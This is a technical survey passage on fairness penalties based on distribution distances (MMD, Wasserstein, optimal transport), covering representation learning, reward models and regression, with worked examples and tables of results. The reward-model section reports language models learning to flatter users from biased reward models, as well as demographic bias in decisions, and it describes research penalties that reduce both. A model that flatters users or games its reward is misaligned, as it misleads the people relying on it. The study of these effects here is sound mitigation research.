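Penalizing the distance between every pair of K groups requires computing K(K − 1)/2 distances. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) compute only one in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*. At each step, they draw a sample from every group, cut each sample at a random point, and put the first parts into one batch and the second parts into another. The two batches mix the groups in different proportions. If the representation doesn't depend on the group, its distribution is the same in both batches, so they use the distance between the two distributions as the penalty.

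In their synthetic test, a strong MMD penalty (λ = 10) destroyed useful information. A classifier could no longer predict the group from the representation, but label accuracy also fell to 54.2%, close to guessing. They attribute this to a strong correlation between the label and the group. In their equations, however, the label and the group are independent, and one feature depends only on the label. Keeping only that feature would give about 69% accuracy with no information about the group. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the training, not from a conflict between predicting the label and hiding the group.

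Age and income have no groups to pair. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, define the expected IPM, which compares the representations of people with each attribute value s with those of everyone and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EIPM}(Z;S)=\mathbb E_{s}\big[\,D_{\mathcal F}(P_{Z\mid S=s},\,P_Z)\,\big]$$

If the head is in the generator, the same two-line argument bounds generalised demographic parity, the average distance between the mean score at each age and the overall mean score. This distance is 0.18 in the earlier example where scores rise and then fall with age. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, the expected IPM is 2p(1 − p) times the ordinary IPM, or half of it for equal groups and 0.18 of it for a 10% minority. Because the expected IPM is an average, a large gap at only a few ages barely raises it.

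A dataset may contain only one person of an exact age, or none, so for each person Kong and colleagues estimate the distribution at that person's age from everyone else, giving more weight to people of similar age. The smoothing applies only to the attribute, and the error does not grow with the dimension of z. They chose the MMD because it has a closed form, whereas W1 or the sigmoid IPM would require a separate search for the best test function for every person in the batch.

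In a simulation with 100 people, this estimate was much more accurate than estimates that cut the attribute into two, three or four bins, and the binned estimates became more biased as bins were added. Kong and colleagues trained encoders with 50-dimensional representations and linear heads to predict income, with age as the attribute, and crime rates, with a community's share of Black residents as the attribute. Their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than penalties on the score itself or an MMD penalty on binned attributes. Adding bins stopped helping after 10 for age and after 3 for the share of Black residents.

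The representation penalty surprisingly did better than the score penalty, which constrains the network less. The score penalty had the lower training loss, so Kong and colleagues conclude that it overfitted. On two social-network datasets, where they saw no overfitting, the two penalties performed about equally. The advantage may therefore be a regularisation effect on small tables rather than a general benefit of matching representations. The method handles only one continuous attribute at a time, and its guarantee covers smooth heads.

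### Penalties in reward models

Developers train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses to prompts, on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with high scores. If the score depends on something irrelevant, such as flattery or the race a prompt mentions, the language model can learn the same dependence.

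*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) adds an MMD penalty to the training of the reward model. It sorts prompt-response pairs into bins by the irrelevant factor, such as response length, and sums the MMD over all pairs of bins. The text describes matching the network's hidden representation, but the printed training objective applies the MMD to the reward itself, which would make it a score penalty like those in the earlier sections. The paper tests an unconditional version and a conditional one, which matches preferred and rejected responses separately, much as equalized odds compares people with the same label.

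One experiment tested the penalty on Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A flattering phrase telling the user they were right was added to the training data so that it appeared in 80% of preferred responses. After training with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

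For demographic bias, they selected 35,567 conversations that mention demographic terms and grouped the terms into 60 bins. They tested the trained language model on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give a patient priority for a transplant, in which only the person's age, race or sex varied. The prompts either stated the attribute or implied it. The numbers below measure how strongly the attributes affected the decision, and lower is better.

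| Reward model | Attribute stated | Attribute implied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |

Some effects moved in the opposite direction from the average. The conditional penalty raised the implied effect of sex from 0.181 to 0.264, and both penalties raised the stated effect of age from 0.007 to 0.018. The results table has no error bars. The conditional version reduced flattery more and the unconditional version reduced discrimination more, so neither is a safe default. On film reviews, where the researchers had linked positive reviews to one topic, the conditional version reduced accuracy on reviews mentioning that topic from about 74% to about 58%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88%.

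Sixty bins also make 1,770 pairs. A minibatch of 120 responses would have two per bin on average, and many bins would have one or none. With so few responses per bin, an uncorrected MMD mostly rewards a narrow range of scores. Chevalley and colleagues use a single distance between two mixed batches, which would avoid the problem.

A second difficulty is that rewards for different prompts have no common scale. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that reward training uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 3 for two responses to a prompt about a woman, and 2 and 4 for two responses to a prompt about a man. Adding 1 to both rewards in the first pair makes the distributions equal and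 the MMD zero, but doesn't change the ranking of the responses to each prompt. Demir and colleagues use a reinforcement learning method that standardises rewards within each prompt, so this change would not affect the language model. A penalty on flattery doesn't have this loophole, because responses to the same prompt can differ in flattery.

Demir and colleagues instead compare the language model's responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in race or sex. They rewrite the responses to one prompt so that they refer to the person in the other, score both sets under the same prompt, and train the model to equalize the average rewards. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model raises overall quality but widens the difference in quality between demographic groups. Later training can therefore reopen the gap even when an encoder or reward model satisfies parity.

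### A W1 critic on a language model, and constraints without a distance

The closest counterpart to Zhao's critic in a language model had a different purpose. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, wanted a reward model trained on English preferences to work in Korean, Thai and Chinese, for which they had only unlabelled text. They replaced the output layer of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with two heads attached to its embeddings. A linear reward head was trained on the labelled English data. A two-layer critic was trained to estimate W1 between the English embeddings and those of the other language, while the language model was trained to reduce that estimate.

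They use a gradient penalty instead of weight clipping. It penalizes the critic whenever the length of its gradient differs from 1, at the embeddings of both languages and at random points between them. Their theorem resembles the bound for parity. If the reward function has slope at most K, the error in the new language is at most the error in English plus K/2 times W1.

Average accuracy in the three languages rose from 0.621 to 0.661. On one set of questions about law, accuracy in Korean was 0.68, against 0.69 for a model trained directly on Korean preferences. The method also helped when the researchers trained on ten labelled examples (from 0.845 to 0.920) and when they moved from formal to informal English (from 0.671 to 0.703). It did little for the move from short arguments to long essays, where the correlation with human grades reached 0.577, compared with 0.857 for a model trained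 on graded essays.

A developer could replace the two languages with two demographic groups and keep the rest of the design. Wu and Choudhury measured accuracy and not the gap between reward distributions, so their results don't show what would happen. Matching the languages also serves a different purpose. It improves accuracy in the new language, whereas matching demographic groups can remove information that predicts the label.

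*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) constrains group averages instead of using a distance between distributions. For each group, it computes the average probability that the reward model assigns to the response people preferred, and it requires this average to be within a chosen tolerance of a reference group's average. This avoids comparing every pair of groups and keeps the gap between any two groups within the sum of their tolerances. Training raises the weight on a constraint while the model violates it, so the developer sets tolerances instead of λ.

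Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity, but it is closer to equal accuracy, because it compares average agreement with people's choices, not average rewards. Like the early mean penalties, it has the weakness of constraining only averages. However, the method guarantees that the violation on the whole population is at most the tolerance plus terms that shrink with more training and as the smallest group grows. Choi and colleagues also prove that fairness carries over from the reward model to the language model trained on it. On census employment records, the gap fell from 0.037 to 0.007 and accuracy rose from 0.877 to 0.889, though the standard deviations (0.026 for the gap of 0.037 and 0.019 for the accuracy of 0.877) are large compared with these changes.

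### Missing evidence for large models

None of these experiments matched a large language model's hidden representations across demographic groups and then measured the score distributions of several later heads. Kim and colleagues came closest, but they trained a small encoder on BERT embeddings and left BERT itself unchanged.

The theory also gets weaker as the representation grows. An embedding from Gemma-2b has 2,048 numbers, so the proportional bound for the ReLU IPM would require a head with more than 1,000 bounded derivatives. A minibatch of a few hundred people has fewer people than the embedding has dimensions, so a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups in the batch perfectly, even if both groups have the same distribution. When it can, the fully maximised sigmoid IPM is 1. A critic trained for only a few steps will not find that classifier, but its output depends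 on how long it trained.

The inheritance argument also assumes that later users keep the encoder fixed and have access only to z. Developers routinely fine-tune the whole model for a new task, which changes z and removes the guarantee. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones, so a small difference between groups in the first sentence can grow in later sentences. The bounds above do not cover such sequences of dependent outputs.

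Answering some requests correctly requires the information that the penalty removes. For example, the answer to a question about pregnancy or prostate cancer screening should depend on the person's sex. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail matters to a correct answer, and trained for equality only where it does not. A penalty on a shared hidden layer affects both kinds of prompt unless the developer applies it only to selected ones.

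## What equal score distributions cost, and when they are the wrong aim

A fairness penalty moves scores away from the predictions that fit the data best, so parity usually reduces accuracy. The smallest possible increase in squared error has an exact formula if the model is allowed to use each person's group.

### The least extra error

Let f be the optimal prediction, which is the average outcome among people with the same features and group. A model's squared error has two parts. One is the error of f itself, which comes from chance and which no model can avoid. The other is the average squared difference between the model's scores and f. The cost of parity is therefore the squared distance that scores must move away from f before every group has the same distribution. With P_g for the distribution of f in group g and p_g for the group's share of the population, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues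 (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, prove that

$$\min_{s\ \text{with parity}}\ \mathbb E\,(f-s)^2\;=\;\min_{Q}\;\sum_g p_g\,W_2^2(P_g,Q)$$

The best Q is the W2 barycentre, whose quantile at each rank is the weighted mean of the groups' quantiles. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, proved the same result independently. The argument relies on the fact that keeping a group's members in order gives them the distribution Q with the smallest mean squared change in their predictions, W2²(P_g, Q). Both papers assume that the predictions have a density. If many people share one prediction, parity may require giving them different predictions at random.

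Suppose the optimal predictions for two groups differ by δ at some rank. Under parity, both move to their weighted mean, so group A's score moves by p_B·δ and group B's by p_A·δ, and the average squared movement is p_A·p_B·δ². Averaged over all ranks, this adds p_A·p_B·W2² to the squared error. If the eight scores in the running example are the optimal predictions for two equal groups, every gap is 0.1 and the increase is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. For yes-or-no outcomes, the unavoidable error is the average of s(1 − s), which is 0.175 here, so parity raises the squared error by about 1.4%. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) also writes the minimum loss under parity as the sum of the unavoidable error and the increase due to parity.

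The optimal repaired predictor, with F_g for group g's CDF and Q_h for group h's quantile function, is

$$s(x,g)\;=\;\sum_h p_h\,Q_h\big(F_g(f(x,g))\big)$$

The rule finds a person's rank within their own group and returns the weighted mean of all the groups' scores at that rank. In the running example, both groups end up with the scores 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85. Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries, where a candidate's fair salary is a weighted mean of their own market salary and that of the person with the same rank in the other group.

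The average extra squared error doesn't show how that error is divided between the groups. If group B were 10% of the population, the average would fall to 0.0009, but the score of each member of B would move by 0.09 and that of each member of A by only 0.01. The extra squared error would be 81 times larger for a member of B than for a member of A.

Squared error is also different from the error rate, as Le Gouic and colleagues point out. At a threshold of 0.5, the repair changes none of the eight decisions. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) reports that if the model may use the group, cutting the repaired score at a threshold gives the best rule with equal yes rates, as long as the threshold reflects how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that threshold is 0.64. On the original scores, the bank would approve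 one person in A and two in B. To equalise the rates, it can approve the person in A who scored 0.6, which is 0.04 below the threshold, or refuse the person in B who scored 0.7, which is 0.06 above it. Approving departs less from the threshold, and both people are approved on their repaired score of 0.65. At a threshold of 0.66, refusing departs less, and both are refused.

### Paying for part of the gap

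The added error grows with the square of how far the scores move, so the first steps towards parity add little. In the running example, closing half of every gap adds 0.000625, a quarter of what full parity adds, and closing the other half adds three times as much. Hu and colleagues suggest such intermediate steps for a company that wants to equalise wages over several periods.

When the gaps between two groups' predictions vary by rank, the choice of distance determines which gaps close. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* derives the best predictions for two groups under a limit on W1, W2, or W∞, which is the largest gap at any rank. All three solutions keep the weighted mean of the two groups' predictions at each rank and change only the gap. For example, two groups of equal size might have optimal predictions of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 in A and 0.12, 0.36, 0.62 and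 0.90 in B, so the gaps are 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20.

| Limit | Gaps that remain | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| W1 at most 0.05 | 0, 0, 0.06, 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| W2 at most 0.05 | 0.008, 0.025, 0.050, 0.083 | 0.0013 |
| W∞ at most 0.05 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0017 |
| Exact parity | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0037 |

The W1 limit shrinks every gap by the same amount, stopping at zero, as a W1 penalty does in gradient descent. It reduces predictive performance the least of the three limits, partly because it is the loosest, and it leaves a gap of 0.14 between the groups' highest scorers. If a lender is deciding about those applicants, a W1 limit leaves the remaining inequality where it does the most harm.

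*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty on total variation either merges two people's scores completely or leaves both unchanged. It merges them only when p_A·p_B times their squared gap is below λ. With λ = 0.002 in this example, people whose scores are less than about 0.09 apart can merge. A's 0.10 merges with B's 0.12, 0.30 with 0.36, and 0.70 with 0.62, while A's 0.50 and B's 0.90 stay the same. Generali Lince and colleagues call this a sufficientarian view of fairness, because it gives equal scores to as many people as possible without losing too much accuracy. They call the W2 penalty egalitarian, because it moves everyone a little.

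A developer who knows roughly where the threshold will be can instead ask for parity only above it. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require the groups to have the same share of people below a chosen score and the same distribution above it. Their examples are patients at high enough predicted risk for intensive monitoring and applicants near the top of a housing list. In the best solution, people in the lower part of their group keep their own scores, capped at the chosen score, and everyone above gets the weighted mean of the groups' scores at their rank. In the running example, parity at every threshold from 0.5 upwards changes the scores of only the top two people in each group. It adds 0.00125 to the error, half as much as parity at every threshold.

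### Models that may not use the group

All of these solutions use a person's group to make the prediction. A network trained with a fairness penalty usually doesn't have the group as an input, so the barycentre formula gives a lower bound on its added error, which the network may not be able to reach.

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size. Half of A lists a sport that only A's members play, half of B lists a sport that only B's members play, and everyone else lists neither. The expected outcome is 0.7 for people who list A's sport, 0.3 for those who list B's, and 0.6 for those who list neither, in both groups. A model that can't use group membership must give everyone who lists neither sport the same score, so parity forces it to give the two sports' players the same score too.

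| Person | Expected outcome | Best score without the group | Best score with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plays A's sport | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| A, neither | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| B, neither | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| B, plays B's sport | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Extra squared error | | 0.02 | 0.0125 |

The group-blind model loses more accuracy and reverses the order within group A, so the person with better prospects scores lower. The model that uses the group keeps the order but gives two people from different groups with identical features scores of 0.45 and 0.65.

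Divol and Gaucher prove for two groups that the reversal can happen in general. The best group-blind score depends on only two numbers computed from the features, the expected outcome and how much more common those features are in one group than in the other. The score therefore depends on any feature that reveals the group, such as the sport, even if that feature has nothing to do with the outcome. They also show that a single score may no longer serve every threshold, because the best parity-satisfying rule at a strict threshold can accept someone whom the best such rule at a lenient threshold refuses.

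Generali Lince and colleagues found that guessing each person's group and then applying the ordinary repair generally fails, because people with a wrong guess get the wrong correction. On their synthetic data, the groups' distributions remained about as far apart as before. Their own method solves the transport problem directly on the two numbers, for exact or partial parity. People whose features are equally common in both groups keep their original predictions.

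This complicates the legal position of fairness penalties, which avoid disparate treatment in US law by using group labels only in training. Divol and Gaucher describe the optimal group-blind model as implementing disparate treatment indirectly, and a flexible network trained with a squared-error loss and a heavy penalty approaches that model. Lawyers would have to judge whether a rule against using an attribute also covers a model that has learned to infer it, and the answer may differ between countries and between lending, hiring and insurance.

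### A penalty in training or a repair afterwards

If the model may use the group, the theory supports repair over a penalty. A sufficiently flexible network with the group as an input, trained on squared error plus λ times squared W2, produces the same scores as a partial repair. The repair needs no retraining, and a developer can change its strength at any time.

The repair also needs no outcomes, only the features and groups of some additional people. Chzhen and colleagues sort the model's predictions for these people, use half of them to find ranks and the other half to look up scores, and add a tiny random number to break ties. If the smaller group has N such people, the largest yes-rate gap is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), which is 19 percentage points for 1,000 people and 6 points for 10,000. The bound is loose, but it holds for any starting model, however poor, and minibatch penalties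 have no similar guarantee. The repaired scores are close to optimal in accuracy only if the original predictions were.

Labelled data can be scarce, which is another reason to work in two steps. Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, study linear models with many features, only a few of which affect the outcome. Developers ordinarily add a sparsity penalty, which sets most coefficients to zero. But in the paper's example, the fairest accurate model subtracts a multiple of the difference between the groups' feature means from the coefficients, so every feature on which the groups differ gets a non-zero coefficient. A sparsity penalty on the combined objective would wrongly push these coefficients towards zero. They instead estimate the outcome model from the labelled data with a sparsity penalty, estimate the other quantities separately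 with help from unlabelled data, and combine the results.

For two competing sparse regressions, the worst-case squared error of direct regularisation provably grows in proportion to the number of features. For a single sparse regression, it grows with the logarithm of that number, so 1,000 features contribute a factor of about 7. These results are for linear models, and a neural network may behave differently.

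A penalty is still the natural choice when the group will be unknown at the time of the decision. Generali Lince and colleagues' group-blind repair also works in that setting and needs only estimates of the outcome and of the group probabilities. They compared it with FRAPPÉ, which trains a neural network by gradient descent to correct an existing model's scores under a fairness penalty. FRAPPÉ was unstable, and as the penalty grew, its error rose without the groups reaching parity. The comparison covered only one gradient-based method on a few small datasets, so it doesn't show that penalties in ordinary training fail the same way.

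### Biased labels

The cost formula measures error against the recorded outcomes. If the records are unfair, a model that fits them worse may be closer to the truth.

Rychener and colleagues prove that when the probability of a good outcome given the features is independent of the group, some optimal predictor satisfies parity without any penalty. If a developer has reason to believe this independence holds for the true outcome but has only distorted records of that outcome, enforcing parity restores a property the ideal predictor would have had. In their example, a person has one binary feature and belongs to one of two groups, and all four combinations are equally common. The true chance of success is 0.7 with the feature and 0.3 without it, in both groups. The records are accurate for one group, but for the other they show a success rate of 0.4 with or without the feature.

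| Model | Error on the records | Error on the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the records | 35% | 40% |
| Best fit with parity | 40% | 30% |

The model that best fits the records predicts "no" for everyone in the misrecorded group. With parity, the best model predicts "yes" for everyone with the feature, in both groups, which is the right rule.

Equal success rates in the two groups would not be enough to justify this. Rychener and colleagues give a second example in which both groups succeed half the time, yet the most accurate classifier predicts success for 20% of one group and 80% of the other. The argument also does not apply if the feature is more common in one group.

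Parity can make scores more accurate if bias explains enough of the gap between groups. Suppose the optimal predictions put group A ahead of an equally large group B by 0.1 at every rank, and bias in B's records accounts for a share b of that gap. Without repair, A's scores are right and B's are 0.1b too low. The W2 repair lowers A's scores by 0.05 and raises B's by 0.05. If b = 0.8, the repair cuts the average squared error against the truth from 0.0032 to 0.0017. If b = 0.2, it raises the error from 0.0002 to 0.0017. The break-even share is one half, whatever the group sizes. A developer who uses the repair to improve accuracy therefore needs to believe that bias explains more than half of the gap, and the training data cannot show whether it does.

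### Salaries by lottery

Parity can also add noise. In another example from Rychener and colleagues, an employer sets job candidates' salaries by predicting their skill. Skill equals college grade for junior candidates and work experience for senior candidates, but the employer doesn't record work experience. Grades and experience are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The best unconstrained model predicts each junior's grade and gives every senior 0.5. This violates parity, since juniors' scores vary and seniors' do not. If half the candidates are junior, the best model with parity gives everyone 0.25 plus half their grade. Seniors' salaries now depend on grades that say nothing about their skill, so in effect the employer draws them by lot. A junior with the top grade drops from 1 to 0.75. By the barycentre theorem the extra error is 1/48, on top of 1/24, so the squared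 error rises by half. (Rychener and colleagues print a more complicated and much larger expression for the error, but direct calculation agrees with the theorem.)

To keep parity without the lottery, the employer would have to give every candidate 0.5, which would discard the information in juniors' grades. The problem arises because the data don't include experience. If the employer recorded it, both groups' optimal predictions would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and parity would not reduce accuracy. A large W2 between groups can be a reason to collect better data on one of them before adding a penalty.

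### Calibration

A score is calibrated within a group if, among the members who score 0.3, 30% have the good outcome, and likewise for every other score. The group's average score then equals its base rate, the share of its members with the good outcome. Parity gives every group the same average score, so when base rates differ, no score can satisfy parity and be calibrated within every group.

In the motor insurance example, the W2 repair would put women's premiums about 6% above their expected claims and men's about 3% below. The gap in base rates also sets a minimum for how much parity increases squared error, because W2 is never smaller than the difference in means. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 60% and 40%, the increase is at least 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

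The repaired scores are still calibrated over the whole population. In the running example, the two people with a repaired score of 0.15 have true chances of 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.15, and the W2 repair has this property in general. But the scores are no longer calibrated within each group, so a doctor who knows a patient's sex would get a more accurate estimate by undoing the repair.

Defenders of parity can answer that calibration is only as good as the labels, because a score perfectly calibrated to biased records in each group passes on their bias.

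### Lowering one group's scores

The distance between two groups' score distributions is zero at parity, whether one group's scores rose, the other's fell, or both moved. Philosophers call it levelling down when the better-off lose something and nobody gains. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down brings no direct benefit to disadvantaged groups. Accepting it requires either valuing equality above everything else or pointing to indirect benefits, such as better opportunities later.

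Repairing the scores can level up or down, depending on the threshold. Suppose the eight scores are risks of a disease, and a clinic offers further tests to people above a threshold. At 0.12, the clinic tests everyone in A and three of the four people in B. After the repair it tests everyone, so one person in B gains a test and nobody loses one. At 0.18, the clinic tests the same seven people before the repair, but the repair lowers one A patient's score from 0.2 to 0.15, so that patient loses a test and nobody in B gains one.

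The objection is weaker when scores divide a fixed sum, such as a wage budget, because the W2 repair keeps the average score the same, so what some people lose, others gain. This doesn't apply to medical risk scores, which don't distribute anything.

If group A scores higher than group B at every rank, the developer can equalize the distributions without lowering anyone's score by raising B's distribution to match A's. This adds 1/p_A times as much squared error as the W2 repair, where p_A is A's share of the population. That is twice as much when the groups are equal in size, but only 11% more when B is a 10% minority. Raising B's scores is also the right correction when bias in B's records explains the whole gap. It increases the number of yes decisions, which a clinic may be able to handle but a college with fixed places cannot. In training, the developer can penalize the distance from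 B's scores to A's while holding A's scores constant in the gradient.

### Who is moved

W1, W2 and the kernel distances on scores compare only the scores, so they don't depend on whose scores move or whether people with matching ranks have anything else in common. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, object that this ignores useful information, and they propose a penalty that takes features into account. In their method, the model's scores are made fair by moving amounts of score from person to person. The size of each transfer is multiplied by the distance between the two people's features, and the penalty is the smallest possible total.

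Suppose group A scores 0.8 and 0.4 and group B scores 0.6 and 0.2, so W1 is 0.2. Equal averages require a transfer of 0.2 from A to B. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if each person in A has a near-twin in B at a distance of 0.1, and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if the nearest person in B is at a distance of 2. The transfers therefore go to similar people where possible. This seems backwards as a measure of unfairness, because giving different scores to near-twins is the clearer wrong but has the smaller penalty.

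Buyl and De Bie tested their penalty with logistic regression on four datasets. When the aim was parity, its trade-off was similar to that of other penalties. For equalized odds, it did better on census income and diabetes records and no better on a Dutch census. They suggest that people with the same label tend to have similar features, which makes the transfers between them more sensible. The method handles several attributes at once and continuous ones such as age. But its constraint concerns only average scores, so it is zero for the running example and, unlike W1, does not compare whole distributions.

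Hu and colleagues raise a related worry about subgroups. The W2 repair keeps the order of scores within each group, so if a model underrates darker-skinned women compared with other women, a repair between men and women leaves them at the bottom of the women's ranking. Hu and colleagues propose giving the common distribution a chosen shape, such as a bell curve for university grades. This can narrow the score gap between the subgroups, but they stay in the same order because the repair still preserves rank.

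Conditional criteria compare only people who are alike in some respect. Conditional parity, which Rychener and colleagues include in their general definition, might require equal score distributions among people with the same qualification. Suppose degree holders score 0.8 and others 0.4 in both groups, and 60% of A and 40% of B have a degree. Conditional parity holds, but the average scores are 0.64 and 0.56. Whether this gap is acceptable depends on why a smaller share of B has degrees, which cannot be determined from any distance between scores.

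In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) use a causal criterion that requires a student's predicted grade to have the same distribution if the student's sex had been different and their underlying ability the same. They prove that in their causal model this is equivalent to parity among students of equal ability, and that the best predictor satisfying it applies the barycentre repair separately at each level of ability. Because their model assumes that ability is independent of the group, the criterion implies ordinary parity and loses at least as much accuracy. Its advantage is that the repair matches students of equal ability.

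In practice, the method divides ability into intervals, and with n students the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1/n, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The method also assumes that ability can be computed exactly from a student's recorded features and group. If the coursework marks that reveal ability are biased, the developer has to know how the bias works before applying the method.

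## Measured trade-offs between accuracy and parity

A model that predicts the more common class for everyone satisfies demographic parity, and its error equals the share of people in the less common class. In the Adult dataset of US census incomes, which most of the experiments below use, about 24% of people earn more than $50,000, so a model that always predicts a low income has an error of about 24%. A penalised model with an error of 23% and almost no gap between groups is only slightly more accurate than that.

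*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses a slightly harder baseline, the straight line between the unpenalised model and the constant one. A penalty is useful only if it beats this line, because a developer can reach any point on the line without a penalty by giving the constant decision to people picked at random. If 40% of people are picked, the gap in yes rates shrinks by 40% at every threshold, and the error moves 40% of the way towards the constant model's.

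### Logistic regression with a W1 penalty

Jiang and colleagues tested their W1 penalty on four datasets. They tried many combinations of penalty weight and step size and kept the one with the smallest W1 summed over pairs of groups, regardless of accuracy. The table compares the penalty with their other method, a post-training repair that matches quantiles and requires each person's group at decision time. Errors are calculated at a threshold of 0.5.

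| Dataset (test set size) | Constant model's error | No penalty: error, summed gap | W1 penalty: error, summed gap | Repair: error, summed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (16,281) | about 24% | 14.2%, 0.806 | 19.9%, 0.044 | 17.4%, 0.042 |
| German credit (330) | about 30% | 24.8%, 0.103 | 30.6%, 0.003 | 25.8%, 0.023 |
| Bank marketing (8,238) | about 11% | 9.4%, 0.610 | 11.4%, 0.050 | 10.0%, 0.062 |
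| Communities and crime (499) | about 30% | 11.6%, 7.649 | 31.3%, 0.039 | 32.1%, 0.680 |

The constant model's errors follow from the label proportions. In the German data, 300 of the 1,000 applicants are bad risks. In the bank data, 4,640 of the 41,188 customers took out the deposit on offer. The crime label marks communities above the 70th percentile.

On the last three datasets, the penalised model makes almost the same decision for everyone. Its error on German credit is 30.6%, which is what a constant model would get if 101 of the 330 test applicants were bad risks. Two other methods in the same comparison, a W1 penalty without the group as an input and a constraint on yes rates at many thresholds, have the same 30.6% error and no gap at a threshold of 0.5. On the crime data, all eight groups have identical yes rates at that threshold, which would be very unlikely if the decisions varied.

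Gaps this small are a warning sign, because even two groups of 165 people with scores drawn from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1 would have an average W1 of about 0.034 by chance. The penalised model's W1 of 0.003 on German credit is less than a tenth of that, so its scores must lie in a very narrow range.

Census income is the only dataset of the four where the penalty produced a real trade-off. The penalised model kept about two fifths of the original model's accuracy advantage over the constant model, while the gap fell by 95%. Its error was 19.9% at a gap of 0.044, compared with about 23.5% at the same gap on the straight line between the original and constant models. The penalty also beat constraining yes rates at many thresholds, which gave an error of 21.9% and a gap of 0.203. When the group was not an input, however, the penalised model's error rose to 23.0%, hardly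 better than the line.

On census income, the repair had a lower error than the penalty at the same gap, and it still gave a useful model on German credit and bank marketing. These results fit the theory that favours repair when the model is allowed to use group membership. On the crime data the repair failed, with a higher error than the constant model, perhaps because the 1,495 training communities were split among eight groups.

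Jiang and colleagues give more weight to another accuracy measure, the error averaged over 100 evenly spaced thresholds. By that measure, the penalised model does better than the unpenalised one on German credit (31.1% against 31.9%). However, the measure favours exaggerated scores. For a person with score s, a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the wrong decision with probability 1 − s if the label is 1 and s if it is 0, so the average error is the average distance between score and label. If 30% of similar people have label 1, the calibrated score of 0.3 has an average error of 0.42, while a score of 0 has an average error of 0.30. A constant score near 0 or 1 can therefore do well on this measure while being badly calibrated.

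### Neural networks with a W2 penalty

Risser and colleagues moved from logistic regression to neural networks and from W1 to squared W2. At each training step, their method builds both groups' CDFs on a grid from a large set of predictions. For each minibatch member, it uses these CDFs to look up the score at the same rank in the other group, then applies the gradient with the density factor discussed earlier. In their largest experiment, the minibatch held 2,000 images and the CDFs used 8,000 more, for which the program stored nothing for backpropagation. The extra images give the lookup much less sampling noise than a minibatch alone would.

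The experiments also included a second version, for developers who want equal accuracy across groups instead of equal rates of positive predictions. It applies the same penalty to the distributions of squared errors in the two groups.

On the census data, with groups defined by sex, the network had three hidden layers and trained for 100 epochs on batches of 50. The yes-rate ratio below is the lower of the two groups' yes rates divided by the higher, so the 80% rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

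| Model | Accuracy | Yes-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.47 |
| Neural network | 82% | 0.37 |
| Neural network, W2 penalty | 78% | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, W1 penalty | 65% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression, covariance constraint for parity | 66% | 0.95 |
| Constant model | 76% | no yes decisions |

The two models that satisfy the 80% rule are about ten points less accurate than the constant model. The penalised network is two points more accurate than the constant model but does not satisfy the rule.

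Average accuracy also hides differences in error rates between men and women. Risser and colleagues report how often the network predicts high income for each group, separately for people with high and low incomes. Combining these rates with the shares of high earners in the census data (about 30% of men and 11% of women) gives approximate error rates. The network misclassifies about 22% of men and 8% of women without the penalty, and about 22% and 20% with it. Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from women, because the share of low-income women whom the network classifies as high earners rises from 5% to 20%. In lending, the same kind of error would give women loans they may be unable to repay.

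In one experiment, a network learned to tell handwritten digits of 5 and above from smaller ones. The researchers turned a random half of the images upside down to create a second group, and mislabeled 65% of the sevens in that group's training data. They left the test labels correct. The penalty raised the ratio of the two groups' yes-rates on the test set from 0.86 to 0.96. Accuracy rose slightly in the upside-down group, from 92% to 93%, and fell from 96% to 95% in the other. The upside-down group's true positive rate rose from 83% to 91%. Biased labels explained the whole gap between the groups, which is the case where parity should help.

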